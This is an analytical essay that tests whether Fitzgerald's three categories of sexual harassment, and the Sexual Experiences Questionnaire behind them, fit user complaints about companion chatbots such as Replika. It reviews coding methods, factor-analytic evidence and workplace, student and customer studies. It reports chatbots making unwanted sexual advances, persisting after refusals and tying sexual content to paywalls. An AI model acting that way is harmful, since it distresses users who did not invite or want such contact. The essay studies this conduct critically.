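# Fitzgerald's three categories of sexual harassment applied to companion chatbots

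## Companion chatbots, sexual harassment and the coding question

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product sold as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. A prominent example is Replika, which Luka released in 2017 and which had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Since its first year, some users have complained that Replika made unwanted sexual advances. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) named this behaviour in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* and proposed that it takes the same three forms as harassment between people: gender harassment, unwanted sexual attention and sexual coercion. The psychologist Louise Fitzgerald and her colleagues developed these categories with workplaces and universities in mind. Testing the proposal requires knowing how the apps work, what the categories mean in the workplace, and how researchers sort text into categories.

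### How the apps work

People use companion chatbots as therapists, friends and romantic partners, according to *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of race-coded AI companions. Character.AI and Nomi offer ready-made characters, while some users prompt a general assistant such as ChatGPT to act as a companion. Replika users design their own. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, they choose the character's skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, then talk to it by text, voice message or call.

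The user also sets a relationship type. Replika's help page *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor, and each sets the tone of the chat. Only "friend" is free. Someone who chose "brother" or "mentor" paid for a relationship without romance, so an advance they complain about went against a recorded choice. The friend setting is weaker evidence of what a user wants, because free users can select nothing else.

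Replika says its paid tier, Replika Pro, includes romantic partner status, role-play during voice calls, and "unblurred messages and photos", including romantic selfies. A free user may therefore receive a blurred picture from the character with an offer to pay for a clear view, so the same message can be both an advance from the character and a sales pitch from the company. Reviewers in the 2025 study described receiving such pictures and offers.

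In role-play, users build a scene around the conversation by writing actions or expressions, such as a laugh or a nod, between asterisks. Replika's *How does role play work* says that the scene can explore any topic or setting. The chatbot can also write actions, and it can narrate a kiss or an assault in the same way as a nod.

Sexual content is not a fault in itself, and many adults want it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play with chatbots, drew on Reddit posts in which a small group of users described surprise, annoyance or distress at how readily the bots turned to sex. Frustration at too little sexual content was far more common. But Luka has also promoted Replika to people who want "a friend with no judgment, drama or social anxiety", as quoted in Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, and in mid-2026 Apple's App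 Store still listed it under Health & Fitness, with an age rating of 18+. Users therefore come to the same software with quite different expectations. Harassment differs from a feature that works as intended in that the behaviour is unwelcome, meaning that the user neither invited nor wanted it.

### Three psychological categories and two legal forms

The US National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a review of decades of research, uses Fitzgerald's three categories of sexual harassment. Gender harassment is behaviour that conveys insulting, hostile or degrading attitudes about a gender but does not seek sexual cooperation, as when a colleague tells a woman that she is not smart enough for science. Unwanted sexual attention is sexual or romantic behaviour that the target finds offensive and neither wants nor returns, as when a co-worker keeps asking for a date after several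 refusals. Sexual coercion is the use of bribes or threats to obtain sexual cooperation, as when a supervisor makes a promotion depend on sex. Gender harassment is by far the most common category at work, although the public tends to think of the other two. Fitzgerald and her colleagues based a survey on these categories, the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire (SEQ), which asks about specific behaviours.

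American law divides sexual harassment differently, into two forms. Courts first recognised it in cases where women lost their jobs after rejecting an employer's advances, such as *Barnes v. Costle* in 1977. Lawyers call this form quid pro quo ("this for that"), meaning sex in exchange for job treatment. Courts soon accepted a second form, the hostile environment, in which sexual or sexist conduct makes the workplace abusive even without an offer or threat. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, included both in its 1980 guidelines. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sexual harassment* (2019), covers unwelcome sexual conduct when submission is a condition of employment, when an employer bases decisions on the worker's response, or when the conduct unreasonably interferes with work or creates an "intimidating,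 hostile, or offensive" environment.

Fitzgerald's three categories only partly match the legal ones. Sexual coercion at work is quid pro quo harassment by definition. Unwanted sexual attention and gender harassment, which psychologists treat as separate categories, can both contribute to what the law calls a hostile environment.

They also have different thresholds. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a hostile environment breaks the law only if the conduct is severe or pervasive enough to alter the conditions of the victim's employment. The EEOC's *Policy Guidance on Current Issues of Sexual Harassment* (1990) explains how investigators were to apply that test, looking for instance at how often the conduct occurred and whether it was verbal, physical or both. A single demeaning joke about women is gender harassment to a psychologist and will usually fall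 short of a violation in court. The psychologist classifies a behaviour. The court decides whether the behaviour crossed a line and whether the employer must answer for it. (The 1990 guidance is now history. The agency replaced it in 2024, and EEOC (2026) announced a 2–1 vote to rescind the replacement, while its chair, Andrea Lucas, said that the statutes and the Supreme Court's precedents remain in place.)

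The *Vinson* test of whether advances were unwelcome applies to chatbots better than the threshold does. The plaintiff said that she had submitted to her supervisor for fear of losing her job, and the Court held that the proper question was whether she had shown the advances to be unwelcome, not whether she had taken part voluntarily. Under the 1990 guidance, an employee who at first joins in willingly and later stops must clearly tell the other person that the conduct is no longer welcome. Similarly, a chatbot user who enjoyed an erotic role-play on Monday may want only to talk on Tuesday, and the earlier participation does not settle whether Tuesday's advance is welcome.

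Employment law does not cover these cases because a Replika user does not work for Luka. Calling a chatbot's message unwanted sexual attention describes the message without making a legal finding.

### What a coding scheme has to do

A coding scheme is a set of categories with rules for assigning text to them. The text might be a sentence, a chat message or a whole app review. In the methods textbook *Content Analysis*, Berg asks researchers to set explicit rules before the analysis begins. The rules should account for every variation in the material, and researchers should apply them rigidly enough for other readers to get the same or comparable results.

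Vague definitions can lead coders to apply a category to text that does not belong in it, or to overlook text that does. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, a guide to analysing the language of medical consultations, calls these errors overcoding and undercoding. A scheme must also be exhaustive. Adding a category called "other" achieves this on paper, but it is harder to make an exhaustive scheme useful. If a third of the cases land in "other", the scheme lacks a category it needs, or the texts contain too little detail to sort.

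Whether categories must exclude one another depends on the material. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, give the example of a traveller who asks what a hotel costs in Nizhny Novgorod. The question fits both "accommodation" and "price", so a coder who must pick one will lose half of its meaning. App reviews raise the same difficulty, since one short complaint may report an insult, an advance and a demand for money. Researchers can require the best single fit, or they can make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, so that a review can have several labels. The second approach suits harassment better, provided that researchers don't add up the percentages as if they were shares of a whole.

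The test of a coding scheme's rules is intercoder reliability, which Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, define as the extent to which independent judges make the same coding decisions. The simplest measure, the percentage of items on which two coders agree, can mislead badly. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova point out that if each coder, without reading anything, put a random 10 percent of items in one category and the other 90 percent in another, they would still agree on 82 percent of the items (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82).

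Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In words, it is the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the proportion of items on which the coders agreed, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance. Pₑ is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items the first coder put in the category times the share the second coder put there. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the example, coders who agreed on 82 percent of the items would score 0, and coders who agreed on 91 percent would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

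The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare categories, and some kinds of chatbot harassment are rare in the data. Kappa in this form requires mutually exclusive categories. Where an item can carry several labels, researchers commonly calculate a separate kappa for the yes-or-no decision on each category, then average the results or pool the underlying agreement figures. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) reviews these methods and extends them to larger groups of coders. Separate figures for each category also show which definition is causing disagreement.

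A high kappa shows only that coders can apply the rules consistently. If the rules require coders to classify every paywall as sexual coercion, they may agree perfectly while using the term for something Fitzgerald would not have recognised as coercion.

### The proposal under test

Namvarpour and colleagues define AI-induced sexual harassment as "unwanted, unwelcome, and inappropriate sexual behavior" by an AI system, where that behaviour makes the digital setting hostile, crosses the user's boundaries or distresses the user. They restate each of the three forms of sexual harassment in a line, citing a 1995 article by Fitzgerald, Gelfand and Drasgow.

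| Category | At work, after the National Academies | By an AI system, after Namvarpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender harassment | Insulting, hostile or degrading attitudes about a gender, with no aim of sexual cooperation | Content that reinforces harmful stereotypes, objectifies people or engages in sexually inappropriate discourse |
| Unwanted sexual attention | Unwelcome, unreciprocated and offensive advances, without professional rewards or threats | Starting sexually explicit conversations, or persisting in them, despite the user's objections |
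| Sexual coercion | Advances that make conditions of work or study depend on sexual cooperation | Pressure to engage in explicit interactions, sometimes through paywalls or persistent role-play |

The wording has changed in each row. "Sexually inappropriate discourse" brings sexual talk into gender harassment, where it may be hard to tell from an advance. Persistence appears under both attention and coercion, and coercion no longer requires a bribe or a threat, because pressure is enough. The definition also does not fully cover its first form, gender harassment, because it includes only sexual behaviour. A chatbot that tells a woman she is too stupid for physics has said nothing sexual, but the remark is gender harassment in Fitzgerald's sense.

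These adaptations might be sensible, but the study does not show whether they are, because the mapping appears in its discussion section and played no part in the coding. The researchers analyzed 800 reviews that complained of sexual harassment by Replika and developed 13 codes. Seven describe the context of an incident, such as persistence after a refusal or an unwanted exchange of photos, and six describe users' concerns and reactions. Two annotators compared their coding on successive samples until kappa reached at least 0.6 for each code. In the final round the scores ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, and one annotator then coded the remaining reviews. Those scores support the 13 codes, but the study reports no counts or kappa scores for the three forms of harassment, so it is unknown how many of the 800 complaints each form would cover and whether two readers would agree on which.

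*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, nevertheless adopts the term "AI-induced sexual harassment" for unwanted advances within role-play.

Applying the three forms to chatbots means doing without several features of the workplace, including a job. The original definition of sexual coercion depends on conditions of work or study. A companion app controls neither, but it can offer or withhold paid features and the character's company.

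Quid pro quo harassment also involves a power imbalance, in which the harasser controls rewards and punishments that the target cannot easily do without. Namvarpour and colleagues see a parallel in users who depend on the chatbot for emotional support and may put up with its advances to keep that support. The parallel is plausible for some users but weak for those who deleted the app and wrote a one-star review.

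Finally, a chatbot has no body. Unwanted sexual attention at work includes touching, hugging and stroking, and can include assault. A chatbot can use only text, images and a voice, although it can describe all of those acts in role-play. One user in the teenage study wrote that the bots "kept making unwanted advances, forcing closeness, and restraining the character". The bots were restraining a character in a story, and the user sometimes dealt with this by editing the chatbot's message.

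## How the three categories were derived and measured

### Five types from students' accounts

The three categories began as five. In 1980 the National Advisory Council on Women's Educational Programs, a US federal body, published Frank Till's report on the sexual harassment of students, the first federal report on the subject. Simonson recalls in *The Rise and Decline of the Advisory Council on Women's Educational Equity* (2012) that the council had called for information about students' experiences and received many anecdotes.

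Till sorted the accounts into five types. Cortina and Berdahl's research review, *Sexual Harassment in Organizations*, lists them as sexist remarks and behaviour, offensive advances with no penalty for refusing, promises of reward for sex, threats of punishment for refusing it, and sexual assault.

This material is more like the app reviews in the Replika study than a survey. People with something to report described it in their own words, and a researcher then looked for kinds of harassment in the descriptions. Such a collection can show which kinds exist but not how common each one is, because people who answer a public call select themselves.

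According to *Measuring Sexual Harassment* (Fitzgerald, Gelfand and Drasgow, 1995), Till claimed that the types covered every example of harassment and formed a rough scale of severity. Fitzgerald also claims that the three categories cover every example, but does not treat them as a scale of severity.

### From five types to three

In 1988 Fitzgerald and seven co-authors published the first Sexual Experiences Questionnaire. They wrote several questions for each of Till's types, drawing on earlier literature, focus groups and expert advice. Each question described a behaviour, and the respondent answered "never", "once" or "more than once". The words "sexual harassment" appeared only at the end, in a question about whether the respondent had ever experienced it.

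The researchers left the term "sexual harassment" until the final question because women who report the same experience differ in whether they call it harassment. Answers to the gender harassment questions had an average correlation of only .15 with answers to the final question, and even the questions about threats reached only .37. (A correlation of 0 means two answers are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.) According to the National Academies, more than half of working women report sexually harassing behaviour at work, but fewer than 20 percent of those women describe it as sexual harassment. Women who have experienced gender harassment are over seven times less likely to use the term than women who have experienced advances or coercion. A collection of complaints about sexual harassment, such as the 800 Replika reviews, will therefore tend to undercount gender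 harassment.

The table follows each of Till's types into the questionnaire and then into the three categories that replaced them.

| Till's type (1980) | A behaviour from the first SEQ (1988) | Category in the three-part model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender harassment | Habitually telling suggestive stories or offensive jokes | Gender harassment |
| Seductive behaviour | Pursuing a romantic sexual relationship after being discouraged | Unwanted sexual attention |
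| Sexual bribery | Hinting at a reward, such as preferential treatment, for sex | Sexual coercion |
| Sexual coercion | Making someone suffer for refusing sex | Sexual coercion |
| Sexual imposition or assault | Trying to stroke or fondle someone against her wishes | Unwanted sexual attention |

For Till, "sexual coercion" meant threats alone. For Fitzgerald it covers bribes as well.

Fitzgerald and colleagues reduced the five categories to three for statistical and logical reasons. In a 1985 conference paper, Fitzgerald and Shullman had analysed SEQ answers and found that three dimensions were enough to account for the variation. Fitzgerald and colleagues also saw no advantage in separating bribes from threats, because a manager who offers a promotion in exchange for sex has also told the employee what will happen if she refuses. They rejected James Gruber's system of 11 specific types because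 its group of "verbal requests" mixed sexual bribery with ordinary advances, which blurred the legal line between quid pro quo and a hostile environment.

The same three researchers then tested the model on 307 female employees, 434 American university women and 389 students at Brazilian universities, who answered in Portuguese. The model still fitted the data closely when they required every question to belong to the same category, with the same strength, in all three groups. This is the main evidence that the categories describe a real pattern that isn't specific to one country, although all three groups came from a workplace or a university.

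With the types merged, unwanted sexual attention ranges from repeated dinner invitations to sexual assault, so coding a text under this category records little about how severe the incident was. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought type and severity were separate, and in the later workplace questionnaire they left a question about attempted rape out of the category's score. Researchers who use the three categories to code text need a separate code for severity if they want to measure it.

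### The 17 questions and their places

The 1995 workplace version, the SEQ-W, started with 54 questions. After a pilot with 150 female graduate students at the University of Illinois, the researchers kept 20. Eighteen belonged to the three categories, one asked about attempted rape, and one asked directly about sexual harassment. They later dropped a coercion question from the analysis because its answers hardly varied, which left 17 questions in the three categories.

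Each question begins "Have you ever been in a situation where a supervisor or coworker", as EMERGE's *Sexual Experiences Questionnaire-Workplace (SEQ-W)* gives it. (EMERGE is an online collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego.) The respondent then rates how often the behaviour occurred on a five-point scale. The published list gives the questions in shortened form:

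| Category | Behaviours in the questions |
|---|---|
| Gender harassment (5) | Suggestive stories; crude sexual remarks; offensive remarks; a display of offensive materials; sexist comments |
| Unwanted sexual attention (7) | Attempts to discuss sex; unwanted sexual attention; staring or leering; attempts to establish a sexual relationship; repeated requests for drinks or dinner despite rejection; touching that causes discomfort; attempts to stroke or fondle |
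| Sexual coercion (5) | A subtle bribe; a subtle threat; making good treatment depend on cooperation; making the target afraid of poor treatment if she does not cooperate; actual consequences for refusing |

Taken literally, the opening words exclude a chatbot, which is neither a supervisor nor a co-worker. Anyone using the questions outside the workplace has to replace those words, as researchers have done to ask about customers and strangers.

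A colleague who tells suggestive stories, makes crude sexual remarks or puts up pornography commits gender harassment, although all three acts are sexual. Trying to start a conversation about sex counts as unwanted sexual attention. The distinction depends on whether the behaviour seeks sexual cooperation or, in the phrase that the National Academies adopted, whether it is a "come-on" or a "put-down". The scheme assumes that a suggestive story is meant to degrade, while an attempt to discuss sex is a step towards sexual cooperation.

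Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that, without context, a sexualised conversation could be either gender harassment or unwanted sexual attention. A survey hides this difficulty because the woman only reports that someone told suggestive stories, and the researchers have already decided which category that answer counts towards. An app review has no preassigned category, so if a user writes that "it kept saying dirty things", the coder has to decide whether those things were insults or sexual advances.

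In their 2025 proposal for AI systems, Namvarpour and colleagues included "sexually inappropriate discourse" under gender harassment. This has a precedent in Fitzgerald's questionnaire, although it looks like a departure from her definition.

One of the seven behaviours in the category "unwanted sexual attention" is also called "unwanted sexual attention". The question about it would be useless as a coding rule because respondents have to decide for themselves what counts.

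### What factor analysis found at a utility company

Fitzgerald and her colleagues used factor analysis to test whether answers to the 17 questions fell into three groups. If women who report crude sexual remarks also tend to report sexist comments, a common source may lie behind both answers. The analyst looks for a small number of such sources, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations among all the questions. Each question has a loading, which measures how closely its answers follow the factor. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groups from the data, while in confirmatory factor analysis the researchers assign each question to a factor in advance, then check whether the data are consistent with that assignment.

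The model makes definite predictions. For two questions on the same factor, the predicted correlation is the product of their loadings, λ₁ and λ₂:

r = λ₁ × λ₂

If the questions belong to different factors, the product also includes the correlation between the factors, φ:

r = λ₁ × φ × λ₂

The 1995 study applied a confirmatory analysis to responses from 448 women in professional, technical, clerical and blue-collar jobs at a utility company on the US west coast. The 17 questions gave 136 pairwise correlations. The three-factor model used 20 numbers to explain them (17 loadings and three correlations between factors), which left 116 degrees of freedom. The chi-square statistic measures the total mismatch between predicted and observed correlations, and should be near the number of degrees of freedom if the model is right. Here it was 133.67. A correct model would produce a value at least that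 high about one time in eight, so this result was not a good reason to reject three factors.

The model fit less well by another measure in the same study. The root mean square residual, which is the typical gap between a predicted and an observed correlation, was .207. The researchers considered this reasonably low for correlations estimated from yes-or-no answers, but a gap of .2 is not small. They also did not report how well a model with one or two factors would have fit the utility data.

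That comparison would have been useful because the three factors were strongly correlated, at .74 on average. Crude sexual remarks had a loading of .875, sexist comments .743 and attempts to discuss sex .851. Crude remarks and sexist comments belong to the same category, and the model predicts a correlation of about .65 between them. Crude remarks and attempts to discuss sex belong to different categories, but if their factors correlate at .74, the predicted correlation is still about .55. Hearing crude remarks would therefore predict attempts to discuss sex almost as well as it predicts sexist comments.

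The categories can be distinct even though their scores correlate, because the correlation is calculated across women rather than incidents. The SEQ adds up everything that happened to a respondent, so a woman who heard sexist jokes from one colleague and received a threat from another scores on both scales, even though neither incident was hard to classify. Fitzgerald and colleagues believed that this had inflated the correlation.

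Some of the overlap is real, however. Sexual coercion always includes unwanted sexual attention, since a boss who demands sex for a promotion has made an advance. Gender harassment also often takes a sexual form. Assigning each case to only one category therefore requires an extra rule, such as counting a case with both an advance and a threat as coercion. Making a separate yes-or-no decision for each category removes the need for such a rule.

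The other awkward result concerns sexual coercion. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the questions in a scale hang together. It is a different statistic from Cohen's kappa. In its standardised form alpha depends on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Researchers commonly look for an alpha of .70 or more. At the utility, alpha was .82 for gender harassment, .85 for unwanted sexual attention and .42 for sexual coercion. The gender harassment and coercion scales each have five questions, so their alphas correspond to an average correlation between questions of roughly .48 for gender harassment and only .13 for coercion. A woman's answer about bribes did little to predict her answer about punishment for refusing.

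Much of this is because positive answers were rare. No coercion question drew one from more than about 5 percent of the women (22 of 448), and with so few, a handful of answers can change the result. Fitzgerald and colleagues argued that the low numbers were accurate, since every survey had found sex-for-promotion demands to be uncommon. In *Antecedents and Consequences of Sexual Harassment in Organizations*, Fitzgerald, Drasgow and colleagues (1997) reported almost the same alpha, .41, but their respondents were also women at a west coast utility, apparently the same one, so this hardly counts as a second test.

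The coercion questions have been much more reliable elsewhere. Alpha was .87 in the Illinois pilot, and *Workplace gender-based violence and associated factors among university women in Enugu*, a Nigerian study with a 20-item version, reports .93. The weak result at the utility is therefore a poor reason to abandon the category, although the utility data also give little support for it. Sexual coercion is a separate category mainly because of how it is defined. A coder can recognise a bribe or a threat in a single message, whether or not the two tend to happen to the same people.

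These figures do not measure whether two readers would sort a complaint into the same category. Respondents reported behaviours that the researchers had already assigned to categories. Nobody at the utility read an account and decided which category it belonged in, as people coding chatbot reviews must do.

### Why the behaviours occur together

A factor is a statistical pattern that needs an explanation. Fitzgerald and colleagues compared the SEQ with an arithmetic test, in which addition and division scores correlate because both depend on the same ability in the test-taker. SEQ respondents, however, report what other people did to them, so the reason that jokes, advances and threats correlate must be something outside the respondent.

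They proposed two reasons, and gave more weight to the organisation. Where management tolerates harassment, the same weak norms permit sexist jokes, leering and demands for sex, so all three become more common. The research group measured this tolerance by asking employees what they expected to happen after a complaint. In the 1997 study, women read six short scenes in which a male superior or co-worker committed one of the three types of harassment. After each scene, they judged how risky it would be for the victim to report it, whether the company would take the complaint seriously, and whether the man would face a meaningful penalty. The results generally supported the group's model, in which a tolerant climate and a male-dominated job lead to more harassment, and harassment damages job satisfaction and health.

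The second reason is the harasser's disposition. Some men are more inclined to harass than others, and those who do tend to harass in several ways. A man who tells suggestive stories is also likely to make crude remarks and obscene gestures. The two explanations work together, because such a man may harass more in a lax workplace than in one with firm rules.

Both explanations concern groups of people who work together over months or years. A companion chatbot has no colleagues, and the user usually talks to it alone. The three kinds of behaviour may still occur in the same conversations, but researchers would need chatbot data to show this, because the correlation of .74 gives no grounds for assuming it.

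### Appraisal

A list of behaviours does not show whether the target minded them. Fitzgerald, Swan and Magley included the target's judgement in their 1997 definition, which Cortina and Berdahl quote. Under it, unwanted sex-related behaviour at work is sexual harassment in the psychological sense if the recipient judges it offensive, more than she can cope with, or a threat to her well-being. By this definition, a woman who finds a remark offensive but copes with it easily has still experienced harassment.

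Psychologists call this judgement appraisal. The idea comes from research on stress, where the effect of an event depends partly on whether the person sees it as harmless, irrelevant or threatening. Someone can appraise a colleague's advances as disgusting without labelling them "sexual harassment", and her experience still meets the definition.

It also excludes some experiences. Men often report that they are not upset by sexual behaviour that women find harassing, and some say they enjoy it. Cortina and Berdahl conclude that if someone reports enjoying sexual attention at work, even uninvited attention, researchers probably should not call the experience harassing. Under the same rule, a flirtatious message from Replika could count as harassment for a user who is revolted by it, but probably not for a user who is pleased by the same message.

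The SEQ-W only partly measures appraisal. Some questions include it in their wording, with terms such as "unwanted", "offensive" or "uncomfortable", but the score records how often each behaviour happened. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew this was a limitation and cited unpublished data from Swan in which a simple rating of offensiveness doubled the explained variation in outcomes. A later study, *Sexual and Bystander Harassment Among Part-Time Employees*, measures frequency and reaction separately by asking anyone who reports at least one behaviour to rate how upset they were from 0 to 4.

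Appraisal also makes it difficult to rank behaviours by seriousness. A survey of US federal employees had classed deliberate touching as less severe than unwelcome letters and telephone calls, but Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no basis for this ranking. They wrote that some acts are plainly worse than others, but that people's reactions depend so much on their histories and perceptions that no ranking of the acts alone could work.

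A survey establishes the behaviour but needs a further question to capture the reaction, whereas an app review may describe only the reaction. A one-star review that calls the chatbot "creepy" and "disgusting" without saying what it did meets the appraisal part of the definition, but coders cannot assign it to any of the three categories.

### Disputes over the instrument

The National Academies call the SEQ the "gold standard" for measuring harassment at work and in education. They recommend it over surveys that simply ask people whether they have been sexually harassed, because the direct question produces much lower estimates. The Academies cite Cortina and Berdahl for the phrase, and Cortina has published with Fitzgerald, so the endorsement is not fully independent. The argument for asking about behaviours is still strong, but it concerns how to count the people affected and does not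 settle how many categories there are.

Gutek, Murphy and Douma criticised the instrument in *A Review and Critique of the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire* (2004), and Cortina and Berdahl respond to two issues in that debate. One is that the psychological definition covers more than the law does, so it produces higher figures, which can mislead a court that wants to know how much unlawful conduct took place. Cortina and Berdahl reply that the law has changed over time and varies between countries, and that a researcher who followed it strictly could not have studied sexual harassment before the late 1970s. This reply is persuasive for research on chatbots, where no employment law applies.

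The questions also change between studies, which makes results hard to compare. *Sexual Harassment in the House of Medicine and Correlations to Burnout* describes the SEQ as a series of loosely related surveys and uses its own version, cut from 19 questions to 13. *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* uses a 23-item version with four extra questions and drops the categories by adding all the answers into a single score.

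Defenders of the SEQ compare it with aptitude testing. Arithmetic tests can use different sums and still measure arithmetic, and they argue that the SEQ's questions can likewise vary with the setting because the three dimensions are what matter. Cortina and Berdahl add that the three-factor structure has held up in different periods, cultures and occupations. But the comparison depends on agreement about which questions belong to which dimension, and there is no such agreement for the SEQ.

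The US Department of Defense gave a military version of the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire to more than 28,000 service members in the 1990s. This version has four scales instead of three because it divides gender harassment in two. Sexist hostility means putting people down because of their sex, for instance by treating a woman as incapable of the job. Sexual hostility, which the National Academies call crude harassment, means degrading people in sexual terms, as with the insult "slut". The shortened form has 16 questions, four to a scale, and EMERGE's *Shortened Sexual Experiences Questionnaire–Department of Defense (SEQ-DoD)* lists them all.

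The two lists put one behaviour in different main categories. In the SEQ-W, an attempt to discuss sex counts as unwanted sexual attention. In the military version, an unwelcome attempt to draw someone into a discussion of sexual matters counts as sexual hostility, which is a kind of gender harassment. Displays of offensive material stay within gender harassment but fall under sexist hostility, even when the material is only "suggestive". The same conversation would therefore be classified differently under two questionnaires from the same research tradition. This matters for chatbots because a text-based companion can produce unwanted talk about sex, so researchers coding these conversations have to choose one category for it and state their choice.

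Another criticism of the SEQ, which Fitzgerald and colleagues raised themselves in 1995, is that it covers gender harassment too thinly. Their questions barely covered the hostile and sometimes dangerous treatment of women in mining, on the railways or in the fire service, and the researchers suspected that including it might reduce the correlation between the factors. Cortina and Berdahl point to harassment without any sexual content, and to men whose colleagues mock them for doing housework or for declining to join in objectifying women. Leskinen and Cortina later developed a broader measure in *Dimensions of Disrespect* (2014), with separate parts for behaviour such as treating women like children and criticising them for combining work with a family. A coder who knows only the five SEQ-W questions could easily overlook a chatbot that talks down to its user without saying anything crude.

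### The newest tests

Two studies from 2025 tested the structure in new languages, and neither found exactly three factors.

Soler-Sánchez, López-Pina and Meseguer-de Pedro (2025), in *Psychometric Properties of the SEQ-W Scale*, gave a Spanish translation of the questionnaire to 120 working women, two thirds of them European and the rest South American. The three-factor model fit their answers poorly. Its comparative fit index was .61, when it should be at least .95, and its error of approximation was .23, when it should be no more than .08. An exploratory analysis produced two factors, which the researchers named coercion and unwanted sexual attention. Gender harassment was no longer a separate factor, and sexist comments grouped with suggestive stories and attempts to discuss sex. If the questions kept their original order, as the ones the article identifies did, touching and repeated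 requests for dates grouped with bribes. On that reading, the women's answers separated talk and looks from pressure and physical contact.

The result is suggestive but weak. The researchers acknowledge that a sample of 120 is small for 17 questions. In addition, 83 percent of the women had the lowest possible score on the coercion factor, so most of the pattern depends on a few respondents.

The Iranian study is larger. In *Assessing Gender and Sexual Harassment in Iranian Academia*, Azizzadeh, Azimi Nasab Peyvasti and colleagues (2025) translated the 16-question military version into Persian and analysed answers from 391 students, about 59 percent of them women. An exploratory analysis suggested three factors, but the four scales of the military version fit modestly better in the confirmatory test. With adjustments to both models, the fit index was .946 for four factors and .932 for three.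 The best model's error of approximation was .083, slightly above the researchers' own limit of .08.

Among the four factors, sexual coercion and unwanted sexual attention correlated at .79, and the two kinds of gender harassment correlated at .69. Correlations between factors from different pairs were only .19 to .25. Students who reported advances often also reported bribes or threats, while reports of sexist or crude behaviour were only weakly related to either.

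This is much better evidence for separating unwanted sexual attention from gender harassment than the data from the American utility, where all three factors were closely correlated. It gives less support for separating unwanted sexual attention from sexual coercion. The sample was not random and came from one university, and the low correlations may partly reflect how the Persian questionnaire assigns questions to categories, since it counts unwelcome talk about sex as gender harassment.

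## Uses of the categories outside the workplace before chatbots

### Students

The Iranian respondents were students, and about 1,700 college students had also answered the first SEQ.

For their three-sample test, Fitzgerald and colleagues used a random quarter of the American students so that these women would not outweigh the Brazilian students and the employees. The questions followed the same three factors in separate analyses of each sample, so each question stayed in the same category for students as for employees. The researchers also produced the SEQ-E, a student form of the later questionnaire, parallel to the workplace form, the SEQ-W.

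Sexual coercion needed little adjustment for universities, because a professor can reward or punish a student by raising a grade or refusing a reference. The category applies less well when the harasser is a fellow student, who usually has no control over grades or references. Fellow students can still make sexist jokes or unwanted advances, so gender harassment and unwanted sexual attention apply as before, but the questions about bribes and threats are much less useful.

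### Clients and customers

Customers are outside the organisation, although the salespeople they harass are still at work. In *Insights into Sexual Harassment of Salespeople by Customers* (1999), Fine, Shepherd and Josephs surveyed salespeople with a reworded SEQ, and 58 percent of the women reported harassment by customers. More severe harassment tended to occur when the salesperson believed the customer had the power to reward or punish them.

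Gettman (2003), in *Bringing Sexual Harassment Research in Line with the Service Economy*, objected that rewording the questions assumed that customers harass in the same ways as colleagues. The questionnaire might include things that customers never do, or leave out things that only customers do. Replacing "supervisor or coworker" with "chatbot" carries both risks.

To check, Gettman interviewed 14 professional women, searched the transcripts for the 16 behaviours in the version of the SEQ then in use, and found them all. One client, for instance, had told a woman that she could thank him for a sale by booking a hotel room, which matched the question about bribes. Gettman therefore kept all 16 items at this stage and changed the opening words to refer to a male client or customer.

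The interviews also contained four behaviours that the questionnaire covered poorly, and Gettman wrote a new question for each:

- inviting the woman to a "business" lunch or dinner as an excuse to spend time with her
- giving her more work for the same reason
- leaving her out of networking events because of her sex
- refusing to work with women

Gettman then surveyed professional women across the United States and received usable answers from 346. Two of the original questions, one about sexist remarks and one about displays of sexist or suggestive material, loaded on more than one factor, so Gettman removed them. Gettman kept the four coercion questions in the questionnaire but left them out of the factor analysis because fewer than 10 percent of the women answered yes to any one of them.

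Gettman and Gelfand, in *When the Customer Shouldn’t Be King* (2007), published the same interviews and survey with a different questionnaire. They restored the two removed questions, left out the four new ones and wrote that an existing question accounted for every incident in the interviews. The thesis had conceded that some of the new questions could arguably fall under old ones, so the two accounts differ over judgement more than fact. The judgement still affected the results, which the table gives as the share of women who reported at least one behaviour of each kind. (Sexist and sexual hostility are the two halves of gender harassment in the military version of the SEQ.)

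| Category | Questions in the 2003 thesis | Women reporting it | Questions in the 2007 article | Women reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist hostility | 4 | 85% | 3 | 86% |
| Sexual hostility | 4 | 68% | 5 | 67% |
| Unwanted sexual attention | 6 | 51% | 4 | 40% |
| Sexual coercion | 4 | 8% | 4 | 8% |

The rate of unwanted sexual attention fell by 11 points because the article left out the questions about lunches and extra work. Those behaviours look like ordinary business and are easy to miss with a list written for colleagues. A set of categories can seem complete because coders put an unfamiliar behaviour into the nearest category and lose the detail that made it unfamiliar.

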